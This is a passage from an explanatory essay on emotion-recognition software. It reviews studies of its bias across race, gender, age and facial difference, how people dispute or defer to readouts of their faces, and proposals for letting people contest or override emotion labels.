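| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |

All the differences from White people were statistically significant except the one for smiling Latino people. The models did badly for everyone. More than half of the negative labels for White people were on smiling or neutral faces, as were 84% of those for Black people.

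Khan and Stinson conclude that the models were more likely to give smiling people a negative label if observers saw them as non-White. That may be true, but these percentages don't establish it, because they are shares of the negative labels, not of the smiling people. Suppose a model wrongly gives a negative label to 10% of smiling people in each of two groups, and correctly gives one to 50 other people in each. If the first group has 150 smiling people and the second has 250, smiling faces make up 23% of the first group's negative labels and 33% of the second's, even though the error rate for smiling people is the same in both. A fairer test would compare how often smiling people in each group get a negative label.

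There is still good reason to expect such a bias. Khan and Stinson cite research in which adults were more likely to see Black children than White children as angry. A classifier trained on people's labels can learn their prejudices too, and a shortage of dark-skinned faces in the training data leaves fewer examples to correct those prejudices.

Li, Yeh and Huang (2023), in *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, tested software on posed studio photographs of Western and Taiwanese people. They kept only faces on which at least 90% of human raters agreed (raters had not judged the neutral Taiwanese faces this way), then looked at four emotions. FaceReader was 99.6% accurate on the Western faces and 89.0% on the Taiwanese ones, even though the team had switched on its model for East Asian faces. DeepFace, a free program, scored 87.1%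 and 76.5%.

For FaceReader, most of the gap came from negative emotions. It recognised all of the sad Western faces but only 59% of the sad Taiwanese ones, compared with 100% and 96% of the happy faces. The photographs came from different research groups, so the datasets may differ in more than the posers' race and culture. These errors also have different consequences from those in the audit of training data. Failing to recognise a Taiwanese customer's anger would mean missing a complaint, whereas labelling a calm customer angry could lead to a guard being sent.

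FaceReader was also less accurate on older Taiwanese faces (77.3%) than on younger ones (91.8%), and it recognised anger in only 3 of 12 angry older faces. One of the two Taiwanese datasets consisted mostly of older people and was also harder for the software, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to age.

The evidence conflicts on whether the software misreads women more often than men. Li and colleagues found no difference between men and women for either program. In the AFFDEX test, which used unposed expressions, the software classified 40.0% of men's clips correctly but only 28.8% of women's. The gap was largest for disgust, where it classified 10 of 25 men's clips correctly and 2 of 25 women's. More of the women may have smiled at the disgusting films, which could explain this gap because AFFDEX tends to label any smile as happy.

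### Have newer systems narrowed the gaps?

Higher accuracy hasn't reliably brought smaller gaps. Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, tested seven models on four common datasets. One of their measures was the gap between groups in the share of faces with a given emotion label that the model recognised. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's largest gap for any emotion was between 19 and 27 for race, 10 and 15 for gender, and 6 and 10 for age. (The small age gap contrasts with FaceReader's results on Taiwanese faces.)

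The two specialised expression models, POSTER and CEPrompt, had the highest accuracy, averaging about 62% across seven emotions. ResNet, an older general-purpose network, averaged 55%, but its overall bias score was slightly lower (less biased), at 14.6 compared with 15.5 and 15.4 for the specialised models. These differences are too small to show that the newer models are more biased, but they suggest that developers can raise accuracy without reducing bias.

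General-purpose AI models show a different pattern. Chhua, Hathalia and colleagues (2024), in *From Bias to Balance*, tested several on posed photographs. GPT-4o was 81.1% accurate on Black faces, 77.1% on White faces and 76.2% on Asian faces, reversing the usual gap between Black and White people. Yet they conclude that Black women had the highest error rates. For example, on one dataset GPT-4o mistook anger for disgust 2.1 times as often for Black women as for White women. Both findings could be true if GPT-4o did unusually well on Black men, but the paper doesn't give overall accuracy by race and sex together.

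The overall scores are also hard to compare because the groups did not show the same mix of emotions. In one of the three datasets, every Asian and Hispanic person had a neutral expression, which the models were good at identifying. On angry faces alone, GPT-4o scored 78% for Black people, 68% for White people and 58% for Asian people. Newer models have replaced both GPT-4o and the version of Gemini in the study, so these results are weak evidence of the accuracy a shopkeeper would get today.

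### Faces that move differently

Software that relies on typical facial movements is likely to misread people whose faces move differently. AFFDEX's happiness score depends mostly on raised lip corners, so someone who can't raise them because of facial paralysis would get a low score however happy they were. Training a classifier on observers' labels is unlikely to correct this error. Li and colleagues note that people often perceive those with facial paralysis negatively, and the classifier would tend to reproduce those judgments.

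Autistic people may face a similar problem if their expressions differ from those in the training data. Li and colleagues mention that clinicians use expression software to assess autistic people, and in that setting an unusual expression can be useful information about how someone communicates. The shop screen would use the same expression to infer a mood, which might be wrong.

These predictions follow from how the software works. Measuring the size of the errors would require testing the software on the people concerned, because general benchmarks can't replace such tests. *Automated analysis of facial emotions in subjects with cognitive impairment*, for example, reports that its classifier was 63.3% accurate on AffectNet and 90.1% on posed studio portraits. Neither collection was designed to represent people with cognitive impairment, so the figures don't show how well the classifier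 reads their expressions.

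## What do people do when a readout contradicts them?

The woman in the shop can't dispute her readout, because she hasn't seen it. Researchers have had to show people readouts of their own faces to learn how they react when software misreads their emotions. The most detailed study of this kind used software from MorphCast, whose valence and arousal module can return the label "frustrated".

### A week of selfies

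Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues (2024), in *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*, recruited 22 adults across the United States and gave them a web form to use on their phones. For each entry, participants photographed their face and their surroundings, described what was happening around them and wrote down how they felt. The form showed them MorphCast's readout only after they had done this. They then described the readout, rated its accuracy from 1 to 5 and recorded their immediate reaction. The researchers asked for about ten entries over a week, though some people made only a few and others more than 15. The researchers then went back through the entries with each person in an interview of about an hour.

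People described their feelings before they saw the label, so the label couldn't influence their descriptions. MorphCast's display showed the usual basic emotions, "neutral", and other words such as "suspicious" and "longing".

Several participants noticed that the software kept making the same mistake about them. P20 (the paper identifies participants by number) got "neutral" whatever he felt. P2, P7 and P11 often got "sad", P5 and P18 got "disgust", and the software read P16's normal face as "suspicious" and "distrustful". Their resting faces probably explain much of this, since a resting face changes little from one selfie to the next.

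Howell and colleagues don't report the accuracy ratings, so we can't tell how often participants thought the readouts were wrong. The study's design also encouraged doubt, since the researchers first told participants about the technology's benefits and risks, and included the accuracy rating partly to invite scepticism. At least 16 of the 22 participants were students, and P5 had run a company that produced training data for AI. The study is therefore good evidence of how people dispute readouts, but not of how many would do so unprompted. *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy* (Grill and Andalibi, 2022) cites research on emotion recognition in education in which students questioned the system's accuracy in a survey that hadn't explicitly asked about it.

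### Workshops and a public demonstration

In 2025, Howell and two doctoral students at Georgia Tech ran workshops across Atlanta where people could try an emotion reader the team had built. Participants answered questions about it, then used drawing tools or clay to show how they imagined the technology's future. According to Georgia Tech, many of them challenged the idea that an expression alone reveals an emotion, and pointed out that the "appropriate" expression varies with culture, age and social setting. The team described these themes before it had finished its analysis, and the announcement does not include the number of participants. Howell's publication list, which runs to March 2026, has no title that is clearly a report on the workshops.

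A year earlier, visitors to an evening event on the SS Great Britain, a historic ship in Bristol, tried a free program called face-api.js through a webcam. The Centre for Sociodigital Futures' *How does a computer know how you feel?* reports that many were surprised when it labelled them "happy", "sad" or "neutral" while they felt something else. Visitors it had misread were especially likely to ask for a system that worked every time. A visitor from the medical profession still thought the technology could help to monitor patients' moods, and a parent suggested using it for people with alexithymia, who have trouble identifying emotions.

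The Centre blames the wrong labels on training data that lack diversity, but gives no evidence for this. That may be part of the reason, but a program can also give the wrong label because the visitor's face didn't show the feeling.

Artists have also tried to let people experience a misreading. In *The Body–Algorithm–Emotion Loop*, Shen (2026) describes a screen installation that tracks viewers' faces and gives them an emotion category and a verdict of "compliance" or "noncompliance". The work is a prototype, and Shen doesn't report how audiences reacted.

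### Six ways to respond

People can contest a readout even where there is no complaints procedure. They can dispute the label, the use someone makes of it or the idea behind it. If the woman in the shop looked up and saw "frustrated" on the screen, she could respond in at least six ways:

| Response | What she might say or do | What she would be challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Denying the label | "I'm not frustrated." | What the readout says about her feelings |
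| Explaining her face | "I was working out a price." | The step from this expression to that feeling |
| Testing or fooling the system | She smiles to see what happens. | Whether the label depends on her feelings at all |
| Adjusting her expression | She relaxes her brows and keeps them relaxed. | Nothing openly, but she gets a different label |
| Rejecting the premise | "You can't tell that from a face." | The method, for everyone |
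| Refusing to be read | "Turn it off." | The use of the system, even if it is right |

These responses would call for different remedies. A system that took the price tag into account might satisfy her if she only wants to explain her face, but greater accuracy won't help if she wants the screen turned off.

No study shows how common each response is. Participants in the existing studies were mostly volunteers who had agreed to let software read their faces, saw the result and lost nothing if it was wrong. Someone a guard stopped because of a readout would have more reason to argue, but might also be more afraid to.

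### "I'm not disgusted"

P18's readout was "disgust" whenever he was in a bad mood. He objected, "I'm not disgusted. I'm just, like, not all that happy." He agreed that his mood was unpleasant but rejected the label. Kaur and colleagues, who compared office workers' readouts with their diaries, checked only whether the feeling was positive, negative or neutral. By that measure, many of P18's "disgust" readouts would count as correct.

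P5 objected more strongly. The software kept labeling his expression as disgust, and he wasn't sure whether this meant that he felt disgust or that he *was* disgusting. He found the label offensive, connected it with racial bias in AI and said he was starting to get upset. If the software had then reported a negative emotion, it might have been right, but only because its earlier readouts had upset him.

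P16 said it would be "scary" if the police received a label such as "suspicious" for his normal face. He said he had got into trouble at school without doing anything, because of how he looked to a teacher. The police example was hypothetical, but it shows why it is worse to be wrongly labelled "suspicious" than "happy".

Howell and colleagues suggest that developers could remove or rename sensitive labels such as "disgust" and "suspicion", require a higher confidence score before showing them, or add guidance on interpreting them. Removing a label would prevent some offence but wouldn't make the readouts more accurate, since P18's face would get a different label, perhaps "anger".

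### Explaining the face, or blaming the machine

When the software labelled P2 sad, she said that she has a "resting upset face" and that people ask whether she is all right when she is lost in thought. She reasoned that the software had learned to make the same mistake. This is quite likely, since developers train these systems on observers' labels. P20 likewise said that people had told him he had a neutral face.

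An explanation like P2's accepts part of the readout. She agrees that her face looks upset and denies only that she feels upset. P11 hadn't known that her resting face looked sad until the software repeatedly said so. She decided that this wasn't really an error, because the software had recognised how she looked without knowing the context. (Others begin to doubt their own account of their feelings.)

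Some participants blamed the system. P5 guessed that it lacked data on people like him, such as Indian people or people with beards. P17 suspected racial bias because cultures express emotions differently. P10, who is autistic, said that few autistic people develop these algorithms. P2 wondered whether eyeliner makes the eyes look bigger and therefore more awake to the software.

All of these explanations are plausible, but one person can't test most of them using only their own face. P5 can show that the software is often wrong about him, but he can't tell whether the cause is his beard, his skin tone, his usual expression or the light in his room. Finding the cause would take many faces that differ in one respect at a time. Howell and colleagues describe their method as an informal audit, in which users notice possible problems that researchers can then test systematically. Without users'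 reports, a formal test might overlook makeup, for example.

### Using the mismatch

People don't always argue with a readout that contradicts them. In *Mirror Hearts* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), 32 students watched a 15-minute video about augmented reality while software estimated valence and arousal from their faces. Afterwards, the students used emojis and comments to mark moments when they had felt something. They then saw these reports and the software's readouts on one timeline, with pictures of their faces.

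One student had reported feeling happy to learn about a new Google project, but his readout had hardly changed at that point. When he saw the pictures, he said he looked as if he was "just sitting there bored", although he had been intrigued. Another noticed that her readout had changed at a moment she hadn't marked. She replayed the video and remembered being charmed by a cute pizza.

The students picked 401 moments to think about, and in about two-thirds of them they could match a report of their own with the readout at that point in the video. In the rest, they found a report with no matching change in the readout, or a change with no report. The two-thirds figure doesn't measure the software's accuracy, because the students chose the moments themselves and a readout can change at the right time while still giving the wrong emotion.

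The students' reports were more positive than the software's readings. They chose excited or happy emojis in 59% of their reports and bored or otherwise negative, low-energy ones in 22%, whereas the software detected the two in about equal amounts. A third of the students said problems with memory and attention affected what they reported. Boredom was hard to notice as it happened, so their reports may have missed some of it. The comparison is rough, though, because the software scored the whole video while the students reported only moments they had picked out.

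Chen and colleagues conclude that imperfect readouts can still help people reflect on their learning. That seems right for this use, because other users couldn't see the students' results, and the students could compare the readout with their own report, replay the video and decide what to make of any difference. A shopkeeper who receives only the label can't replay the video or compare the label with the person's own report.

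### Glasses, light and a smile

Some of Howell and colleagues' participants ran small experiments. P21 noticed that the software did badly in dim light and started taking his selfies in brighter places. P11 and P16 thought the software worked better when they took off their glasses. P18 expected sunglasses to interfere with it but saw no effect.

Such a test is logically sound, because if taking off a pair of glasses changes the label while the feeling stays the same, the label depends partly on the glasses. But the results of casual tests are easy to misread. P16 thought the software was probably more accurate without his glasses because the readouts were "more dynamic", whereas with glasses they quickly settled on one label. A readout that changes more often isn't necessarily more accurate, because it may just be unstable. Howell and colleagues do cite evidence that glasses make such software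 worse at reading movements around the eyes, which supports his general suspicion.

The software sometimes labelled P11 "happy" when she smiled and went back to "sad" when she stopped. Her mood presumably didn't change that quickly, so the label depended on her smile. Anyone who can smile on request therefore has a good chance of fooling the software. P4 also pointed out that people can fake emotions.

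People might also change their expressions to get a better label, rather than out of curiosity about the software. These studies offer little direct evidence of this, probably because nobody gained anything from a better label. Someone who knew that an employer was using the readouts would have more reason to do it. Alexandra Teixeira Riggs, one of the researchers behind the Atlanta workshops, points out that people in job interviews already show some emotions and suppress others. P2 thought that women face more pressure than men to be "camera-ready", so the burden of adjusting might fall more on women.

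Grill and Andalibi hypothesise, based on their interviewees' worries, that people might in the long term learn to express themselves in the categories that software recognises. The software would then seem more accurate, and people would trust it more. If people changed only their faces, its readouts would match observers' judgements more often, but not necessarily what people felt. One interviewee feared that feelings could change too, because a trusted prediction of how someone will feel might become self-fulfilling, especially for young people still learning to understand their emotions.

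### Rejecting the premise

Other participants objected to reading feelings from faces at all. P9 said that how people present themselves physically doesn't always match how they feel. P4 thought that a sudden reaction shows on the face but a lasting emotion usually doesn't. P4's objection is a serious one for a camera in a queue, where much of what people feel is probably a lasting mood.

Some objected only to the more complicated labels. P21 thought guilt was too complex to judge from an expression. P13 said he would normally learn such things about someone by watching their behaviour over time, and had "a tough time understanding this as scientific". Their doubts were reasonable, because the word "guilt" probably came from MorphCast's valence and arousal module, in which case the software never checked for signs of guilt.

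Expressions and reported feelings have a modest average correlation, so faces carry some information about feelings, and the objection in its strongest form goes too far. Xingyu Li, who ran the Atlanta workshops with Riggs, thinks participants were right to challenge the idea that expression alone is enough, but also calls facial expressions "very important" to understanding how someone feels. People combine expressions with the situation, body language and what they know of a person's habits.

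P1 raised a different problem, which is that even a correct label does not identify what caused the emotion. Asked about a hypothetical system that flagged unhappy students, she suggested asking them whether something was happening outside school, because the lesson might not be the cause. Similarly, a shopper correctly labelled as frustrated could be frustrated about a late bus, in which case lowering the price of rice would not address the cause.

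### Why some people expect the software to be right

Whether people challenge a readout probably depends partly on how they think the software works. In the summer of 2019, Grill and Andalibi interviewed 13 US social media users about their folk theories, the informal explanations people develop for systems whose workings they can't see. The interviewees imagined that a platform had used their posts to detect their emotions after a good or bad experience, such as getting a job or ending a relationship, but they didn't see any readouts.

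Some people expected the software to be accurate. A 58-year-old woman reasoned that companies have so much data on people's shopping and posting habits that the predictions would be very good. Another person thought that "our technology is smart enough". Neither gave evidence that anyone had compared the predictions with what people felt.

Other folk theories led people to doubt the readouts. One woman said that posts show only a small part of a person's life, and another said that people "brand themselves" on social media, so their pictures may not show their real emotions. A third interviewee argued that people often misread each other's emotions, even though reading them is a useful survival skill, so the computers they build will be imperfect too. The 58-year-old held both views, as she also said that statistics would never capture everything about her.

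Some of these beliefs apply differently to a shop camera. The argument that the system has a lot of data is weaker, because the camera has a few seconds of video of a stranger instead of years of posts. The system may have been trained on a million other faces, but that reveals little about this one. The argument that it sees only a small part of someone's life is therefore stronger. The concern about self-presentation still applies, since people smile politely at shop assistants as well as in photographs.

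Grill and Andalibi didn't try to recruit a representative sample. Only one interviewee was a man, most had at least a college degree, and all had posted about emotional experiences. The interviews are also more than seven years old, and many more people have used AI since then. The interviews show which arguments people find natural, but not how many people believe each one today.

### What people say they need to know

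The same interviewees said that to judge or dispute a result, they would need to know what data the company had collected, how the system worked, what it had concluded about them and what the company would do with that conclusion. Many of the Bristol visitors also asked for transparency about how their data would be used and for clear, informed consent.

Interviewees disagreed about how much technical detail they needed. A 27-year-old thought a company could keep its algorithm secret as long as it made the algorithm's purpose and output public. A 25-year-old wanted an explanation of how the system works. She wasn't "a tech person", but she could ask someone who was whether the explanation was true. She also wanted tangible proof, because a company might say whatever made people feel better.

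Each way of contesting a readout requires different information. The woman in the shop would only have to see the label "frustrated" to deny it, since she already knows how she feels. She would need to know that the label came from her face and not, say, from how long she had stood there to reject the premise. She would need to know whether the shop used the label to choose the next advertisement or sent it to a security guard to decide whether contesting it was worth her time. To show that the system is often wrong about people like her, she would need other people's results, which an explanation of her own readout would not contain.

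The 27-year-old also said that people who think a system is inaccurate can "shrug it off", but that those who have no idea how it works may assume that smart people made it and believe the result. Shrugging it off is reasonable when only the person being labeled sees the label, as in Howell and colleagues' study, but it doesn't change the opinion of a manager or guard who has also seen the label.

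People may also want to change more than their own result. Grill and Andalibi cite a study of social media content moderation in which users wanted fundamental changes to the system rather than appeals about individual posts. An appeal could correct one "frustrated" label, but it wouldn't help P20, who would have to appeal against "neutral" every time.

### Refusing to be read

Studies that show people their own readouts are a poor way to learn about refusal, because anyone who objects strongly enough can decline to take part. Howell and colleagues required a new selfie for every entry so that people would make a fresh choice each time. Participants could stop at any time by putting the phone away.

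The social media interviews give some evidence of how people might refuse. A 20-year-old said that if a platform disclosed that it was detecting emotions, they could delete their posts or stop using it, but otherwise they would have no choice. A 36-year-old woman thought she might change what she shared if she understood what happened to her information, and that even if she didn't, she would at least feel she was making a real choice. Both were predicting their own behaviour, and people often keep using services they dislike.

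A passer-by has fewer options. The woman in the shop has no account to close. She could turn away, cover her mouth or shop somewhere else, though that might mean a longer journey. But she wouldn't know to do any of these unless someone told her that the screen was reading her.

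## Who is right when a person and a readout disagree?

If the woman in the shop had looked up and seen "frustrated", she might have wondered whether the price had annoyed her more than she realised, instead of arguing. In several experiments, people changed their judgement of an emotion to fit a machine's output. In one study, many people thought a machine had read their mood when its output was random.

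### People who took the machine's word

In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis and colleagues (2018) studied this with a sensor for skin conductance (sweating), not a camera. They presented the readings to 64 participants as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or with no interpretation. The interpretation significantly influenced how people judged their own emotions. According to the summary in *The Data-Expectation Gap* (Dritsa and Houben, 2025), a study of smartwatch users, the "stressed" version increased stress and the positive version reduced it. Some participants overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked.

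The sensor could not have shown which word was right, because skin conductance can rise with either state. The words must have caused the shift.

A label based on the face might be less persuasive, because most people have some idea of what their face is doing, while few can sense small changes in their own sweating. But Hollis and colleagues also surveyed 188 people, many of whom expected automatic stress and emotion tracking to give objective measurements. People could easily expect the same of a camera.

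In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) tested an on-screen "E-meter" that did not measure emotion. Its needle moved at random, with a slight drift in one direction, whenever someone typed a word of more than four letters. Twelve people wrote about three recent events that had affected them emotionally, while the meter appeared to assess how positive or negative their writing was. Their median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

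With 12 participants and no working meter for comparison, that rating is weak evidence of how often people are fooled. The drift would also have matched about half of the people's moods by chance. The participants' explanations are more informative. One person excused a mismatch by writing, "I did not give it enough to work with". Another thought the text alone should have scored close to neutral but added that the week had been hard, as if the meter had detected the feelings behind the words. Several people tested the meter by typing cheerful words, and some found patterns in its random movements. So testing a system, as some of Howell and colleagues' participants did with their glasses, doesn't always stop people from believing it.

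Other people trust themselves over a readout. In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), a study of emotion monitoring on social media, four participants reported that their emotion dashboard didn't match what they felt, and people disregarded the dashboard because it was inaccurate. Dritsa and Houben cite research on exercise in which people with a strong awareness of their bodies trusted their own sensations over the device. Deference to the readout is still a risk, but none of these studies shows how common it would be among people who saw a readout of their face in a shop.

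### Learning a machine's bias

A readout can also influence the people who watch others. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. The faces were computer blends of sad and happy expressions, so each set had a correct answer, and exactly half the sets were more sad. Participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

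The researchers then trained a neural network on those answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets. It exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If the faces give no clue to the labels and 53% of the labels are "sad", the most accurate strategy is to answer "sad" every time. The network did this when trained on random labels with the same slight bias. When the labels had that bias but were almost all correct, the network didn't exaggerate it. This is a concern for emotion software in general, because annotators often disagree about faces.

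Next, a new group judged 300 sets of faces. They gave their own answer first, then saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Before seeing any of its answers, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, their first answers were "more sad" 61.4% of the time because they had learned the network's bias.

Other groups saw answers from people, or had false information about where the answers came from. These are the shares of disagreements in which participants switched to the other answer:

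| Actual source of the answers | Participants thought it was an AI | Participants thought it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| People | 31.8% | 11.3% |

Believing that an answer came from an AI made much more difference than whether it actually came from one. This can be rational, because people may have good reason to think an AI is better at a task. In a separate experiment on moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm influenced people just as much as the accurate one, but they thought it had influenced them less.

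A guard who watches labelled faces all day might learn a system's errors in the same way. If the next version were trained on the guard's judgements, it could repeat those errors and make them worse. But the participants judged strangers' faces, and the experiment didn't test whether repeated readouts change how people understand their own feelings. Shen, whose screen installation draws on this research, calls that an open question.

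### Why a person's word counts

Some disagreements have a clear answer. In a test of *Speejis* (2025), a system that adds emotion cues to voice messages, two users disputed their labels, and the researchers played the recordings back. One user conceded that the label had matched what they intended. The other could see why the software had labelled them sad, but said that this was how they spoke and "that is not my feeling", a claim the recording could not test.

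A video of the woman in the shop could likewise show that she lowered her brows, and a group of onlookers could report that she looked frustrated. If she denied either, she could be wrong. Her word has special weight only about what she felt, because she knows what she was trying to do, how she normally feels when she shops and whether the price mattered to her, none of which the camera records.

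Researchers who test whether readouts match felt emotion usually compare them with self-reports. A vendor that relies on such tests to show that its product works is inconsistent if it treats a customer's self-report as worthless when she disagrees with the readout.

Self-report has limits, though. People forget to report feelings, like the office worker who left a pleasant surprise out of the diary. They may also lack the words. Larsen and colleagues point out that people who have opposite feelings about the same thing may have trouble describing the experience. Self-image may also affect what people report. *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (2025), an interview study of people who had reported their emotions in an experiment, found that participants who considered themselves emotionally stable were less responsive to the material than those who didn't. They may have felt less, or reported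 what they expected of themselves.

Asking people how they feel can also affect the emotion. Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, gave people a difficult maths task designed to make them angry or ashamed, and found that their cardiovascular responses could depend on whether they had to report their emotions. People also sometimes lie about their feelings, and an employee may have good reason to tell a manager that they aren't frustrated when they are.

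### A fallible witness and a worse one

These limits don't make the camera more accurate. Suppose 10,000 people pass a shelf and 1,000 of them are frustrated. The system labels 35% of the frustrated people and 10% of the others as "frustrated". That makes 350 correct labels and 900 wrong ones, so 28% of the "frustrated" labels are right.

Now suppose staff ask everyone with the label whether they are frustrated. Of the people who are frustrated, 30% deny it, perhaps out of politeness. Of those who aren't, 98% say so and 2% mistakenly say they are. That gives 105 false denials and 882 true ones, so the person is right in about 89% of disagreements with the readout, even though 30% of frustrated people answer falsely.

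If 90% of frustrated people denied it, a denial would be almost worthless as evidence. The person would still be right in about 74% of the disagreements, because so few passers-by are frustrated that most of the labels would be wrong. Even if denials carried no information, the system would have to wrongly label fewer than about 4% of the people who aren't frustrated, instead of 10%, for the readout to be right more often than wrong.

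This calculation assumes that the camera detects frustration as easily in people who deny it as in people who admit it. Frustration may be harder to detect in people who deny it, because someone who hides a feeling in words may also hide it in their face. In Hoque and colleagues' experiment, most of the students who struggled with the broken web form smiled at the camera.

### Evidence that could favour the machine

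The machine will still be right sometimes. Identifying those cases requires evidence of the feeling that doesn't come from the face or the label. A shopper who denied being frustrated might have abandoned a full basket at the till, or told a friend right afterwards that the shop was infuriating. Either would support the readout, although the remark to the friend would be another self-report.

In the known examples, the office worker's surprise and the student's cute pizza, the readout led the person to give a better self-report, and that self-report was the evidence that the readout was right.

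*Mental AI* (2026) warns that once someone acts on an inference about a person's state of mind, the person's later agreement is no longer independent evidence that the inference was correct. If a guard questions the woman because of her label, she may become frustrated, and an exit survey would then seem to confirm the readout. Showing her the label before the survey could have a similar effect if she defers to it, as some of Hollis and colleagues' participants did.

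A company that wanted to overrule customers would need a stricter test. It could ask shoppers in front of staff how they felt, then ask again in private, when they had nothing to gain by hiding it, without ever showing them the readout. If the private answers usually matched the readouts in cases where the first answers had not, the company would have evidence that its system could detect feelings that people conceal from staff. High overall accuracy would not show this, since most of the correct readouts might be for people who were willing to admit what they felt.

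### The argument for affective sovereignty

Another approach gives the person the final say whatever the error rates. R. S. Kim proposed this in a 2026 framework for emotion software and called it *affective sovereignty*, people's right to remain the final interpreters of their own emotions. Kim would require designers to count it against their software when it overrides a person's interpretation. In simulations, Kim's rules reduced a measure of such overriding from 32.4% to 14.1%. A planned study with 48 people had not yet taken place, so there is no evidence of how the rules would affect users.

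Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, tries to show why better measurement could never remove the need for this right. The argument has five steps:

1. Define the "meaning" of an emotional expression as the distribution of labels that annotators would give it under fixed instructions. For example, 40% might choose "confused", 40% "disappointed" and 20% "neutral".
2. Separate two kinds of uncertainty. Adding annotators reduces uncertainty about the percentages, but it doesn't remove a genuine split between the labels.
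3. Recognise that a confident label doesn't show that there is no split. Software can report "confused" with high confidence even when as many people would choose "disappointed".
4. Accept a principle: if a system can't in principle recover a quantity, nobody should treat its output as settling that quantity. Inoshita compares this to using a scale marked in grams to settle a difference of less than a gram.
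5. Give the remaining authority to the person who has the emotion, because that person has the best access to the context and because wrong labels can distort how people understand themselves.

Inoshita gives people procedural authority over how their emotions are interpreted, which means that they have the final say even though they can be wrong about what they feel.

The second step includes a useful mathematical point. One measure of a split is the chance that two randomly chosen annotators would pick different labels:

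$$D = 1 - \sum_c \theta_c^2$$

Here θ<sub>c</sub> is the share of annotators who would choose label *c*. In the example, *D* = 1 − (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.64. The same measure computed from the labels of *n* annotators is too small on average, with a mean of (1 − 1/*n*)*D*. In the example, it would average about 0.51 with five annotators and always be 0 with one. AffectNet's many single-annotator pictures therefore show no disagreement, however ambiguous the faces are.

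But the distribution can still be recovered. A researcher with five annotators can correct the average error by dividing by 0.8. The estimate for any one picture would still be rough, but 400 annotators would usually put each label's share within about 5 percentage points of the true figure. Inoshita's claim that nobody can recover the distribution holds for small numbers of annotators, but the fourth step is about what is impossible in principle. It is impossible in principle to turn a 40–40–20 split into a single correct label.

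A bigger problem is that the distribution describes how onlookers read a face. Suppose the woman in the shop has a stern resting face that 99 out of 100 annotators would label "frustrated". Inoshita accepts that a measuring system may have some limited authority when annotators agree this closely. Yet people like her most need to be able to contest the label. The fifth step also changes the subject, because she has no special knowledge of how annotators would label her face. She has better evidence about her felt emotion, which the first four steps don't discuss.

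Kim (2026) makes a related criticism in *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap*, a reply to Inoshita. Kim welcomes Inoshita's argument but warns against confusing the spread of annotators' labels with the emotion a person experiences. Kim also argues that people's right to interpret their own emotions shouldn't depend on how much uncertainty remains. A very reliable system might justify a question, a warning or some limited action, but its accuracy wouldn't give it the final say about what someone feels.

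This version is more convincing, though it is a moral claim that the statistics don't prove. It makes sense as a default because the person usually has the best evidence about the feeling and suffers most of the harm from a wrong label. It also sensibly allows an assistant to ask a customer who denies being frustrated whether she needs help, and a researcher to conclude that a participant's diary was wrong. *Mental AI* similarly recommends letting people refuse and override such inferences, while keeping outside evidence available to challenge their interpretation of themselves.

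### Reporting the face and admitting doubt

The simplest change to an interface is to report the visible facial expression instead of an emotion. Anyone with the video can check a label such as "smile detected" or "brows lowered". If someone can't smile because of facial paralysis, "no smile detected" is accurate, but a low happiness score may be wrong.

This works fairly well for someone walking past, because it removes an unsupported claim about her without requiring her to do anything. A shopkeeper could still read "brows lowered" and conclude that she is annoyed, but it would be clear that the conclusion was the shopkeeper's own.

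Shen's installation, which London College of Communication exhibited in 2026, does the opposite. It compares the curve of a viewer's smile with a threshold that Shen set by hand, but then gives a verdict on the viewer. The percentage beside the word "Happy" is the software's confidence that a person is present. Another caption, "91% happiness", never changes. These deliberate tricks show how easily a display can present a measurement of one thing as a measurement of another. Without audience responses, we don't know whether viewers noticed the tricks or became more willing to question real readouts.

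A second option is to show uncertainty. Inoshita suggests displaying the whole distribution of labels, lowering the confidence shown for ambiguous faces, or leaving the interpretation to the person. Larsen and colleagues also favour distributions or continuous scales over a single category. For the woman in the shop, the screen might show that half of onlookers would see annoyance and 40% concentration. That would be less misleading than "84% frustrated", but it would still describe how she looks to other people.

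More information about a system won't necessarily help people judge it correctly. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) found that making a working emotion detector more transparent led some users to think it more accurate and others to think it less accurate. If a system shows a percentage for each emotion, a guard in a hurry may act on the largest and ignore the rest. A system that gave no label when the evidence was weak would protect passers-by better, provided its designers had tested what counts as weak in that setting.

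### Letting a correction count

Inoshita also proposes that operators should disclose which emotion their system inferred and how confidently, and let people correct or reject the inference. To have any effect, a correction would have to replace the label everywhere the system had sent it. If the woman's "I was working out a price" appeared only as a comment below "frustrated", a guard could easily ignore it. Kim suggests testing whether a correction changes what the system does afterwards, and whether people can restrict or delete its stored inferences about them.

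Springer and colleagues describe KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts and let them edit the result. Users hesitated to correct it even when they thought it was wrong, so an operator shouldn't take a lack of corrections as evidence that emotion labels are accurate. It would be better to ask people how they feel before showing them a label, as Howell and colleagues did, so that they don't have to contradict it.

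Such designs suit an app with a regular user but work badly in a shop. The woman would have to know that the system had labelled her, and the screen might change its advertisement before she found out how to object. To correct a stored label later, she would have to show which record was hers. The operator might then need to keep her picture or identify her, which would make the system more intrusive for everyone who passed it.

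*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) names the broader aim of designing systems from the start so that people can challenge them. Shen summarises contestability as people's ability to understand and challenge algorithmic decisions made about them, and presents the installation as an example. But exposing a threshold only helps people understand a decision. A viewer who thinks the threshold is unfair can't change it or appeal against the verdict.

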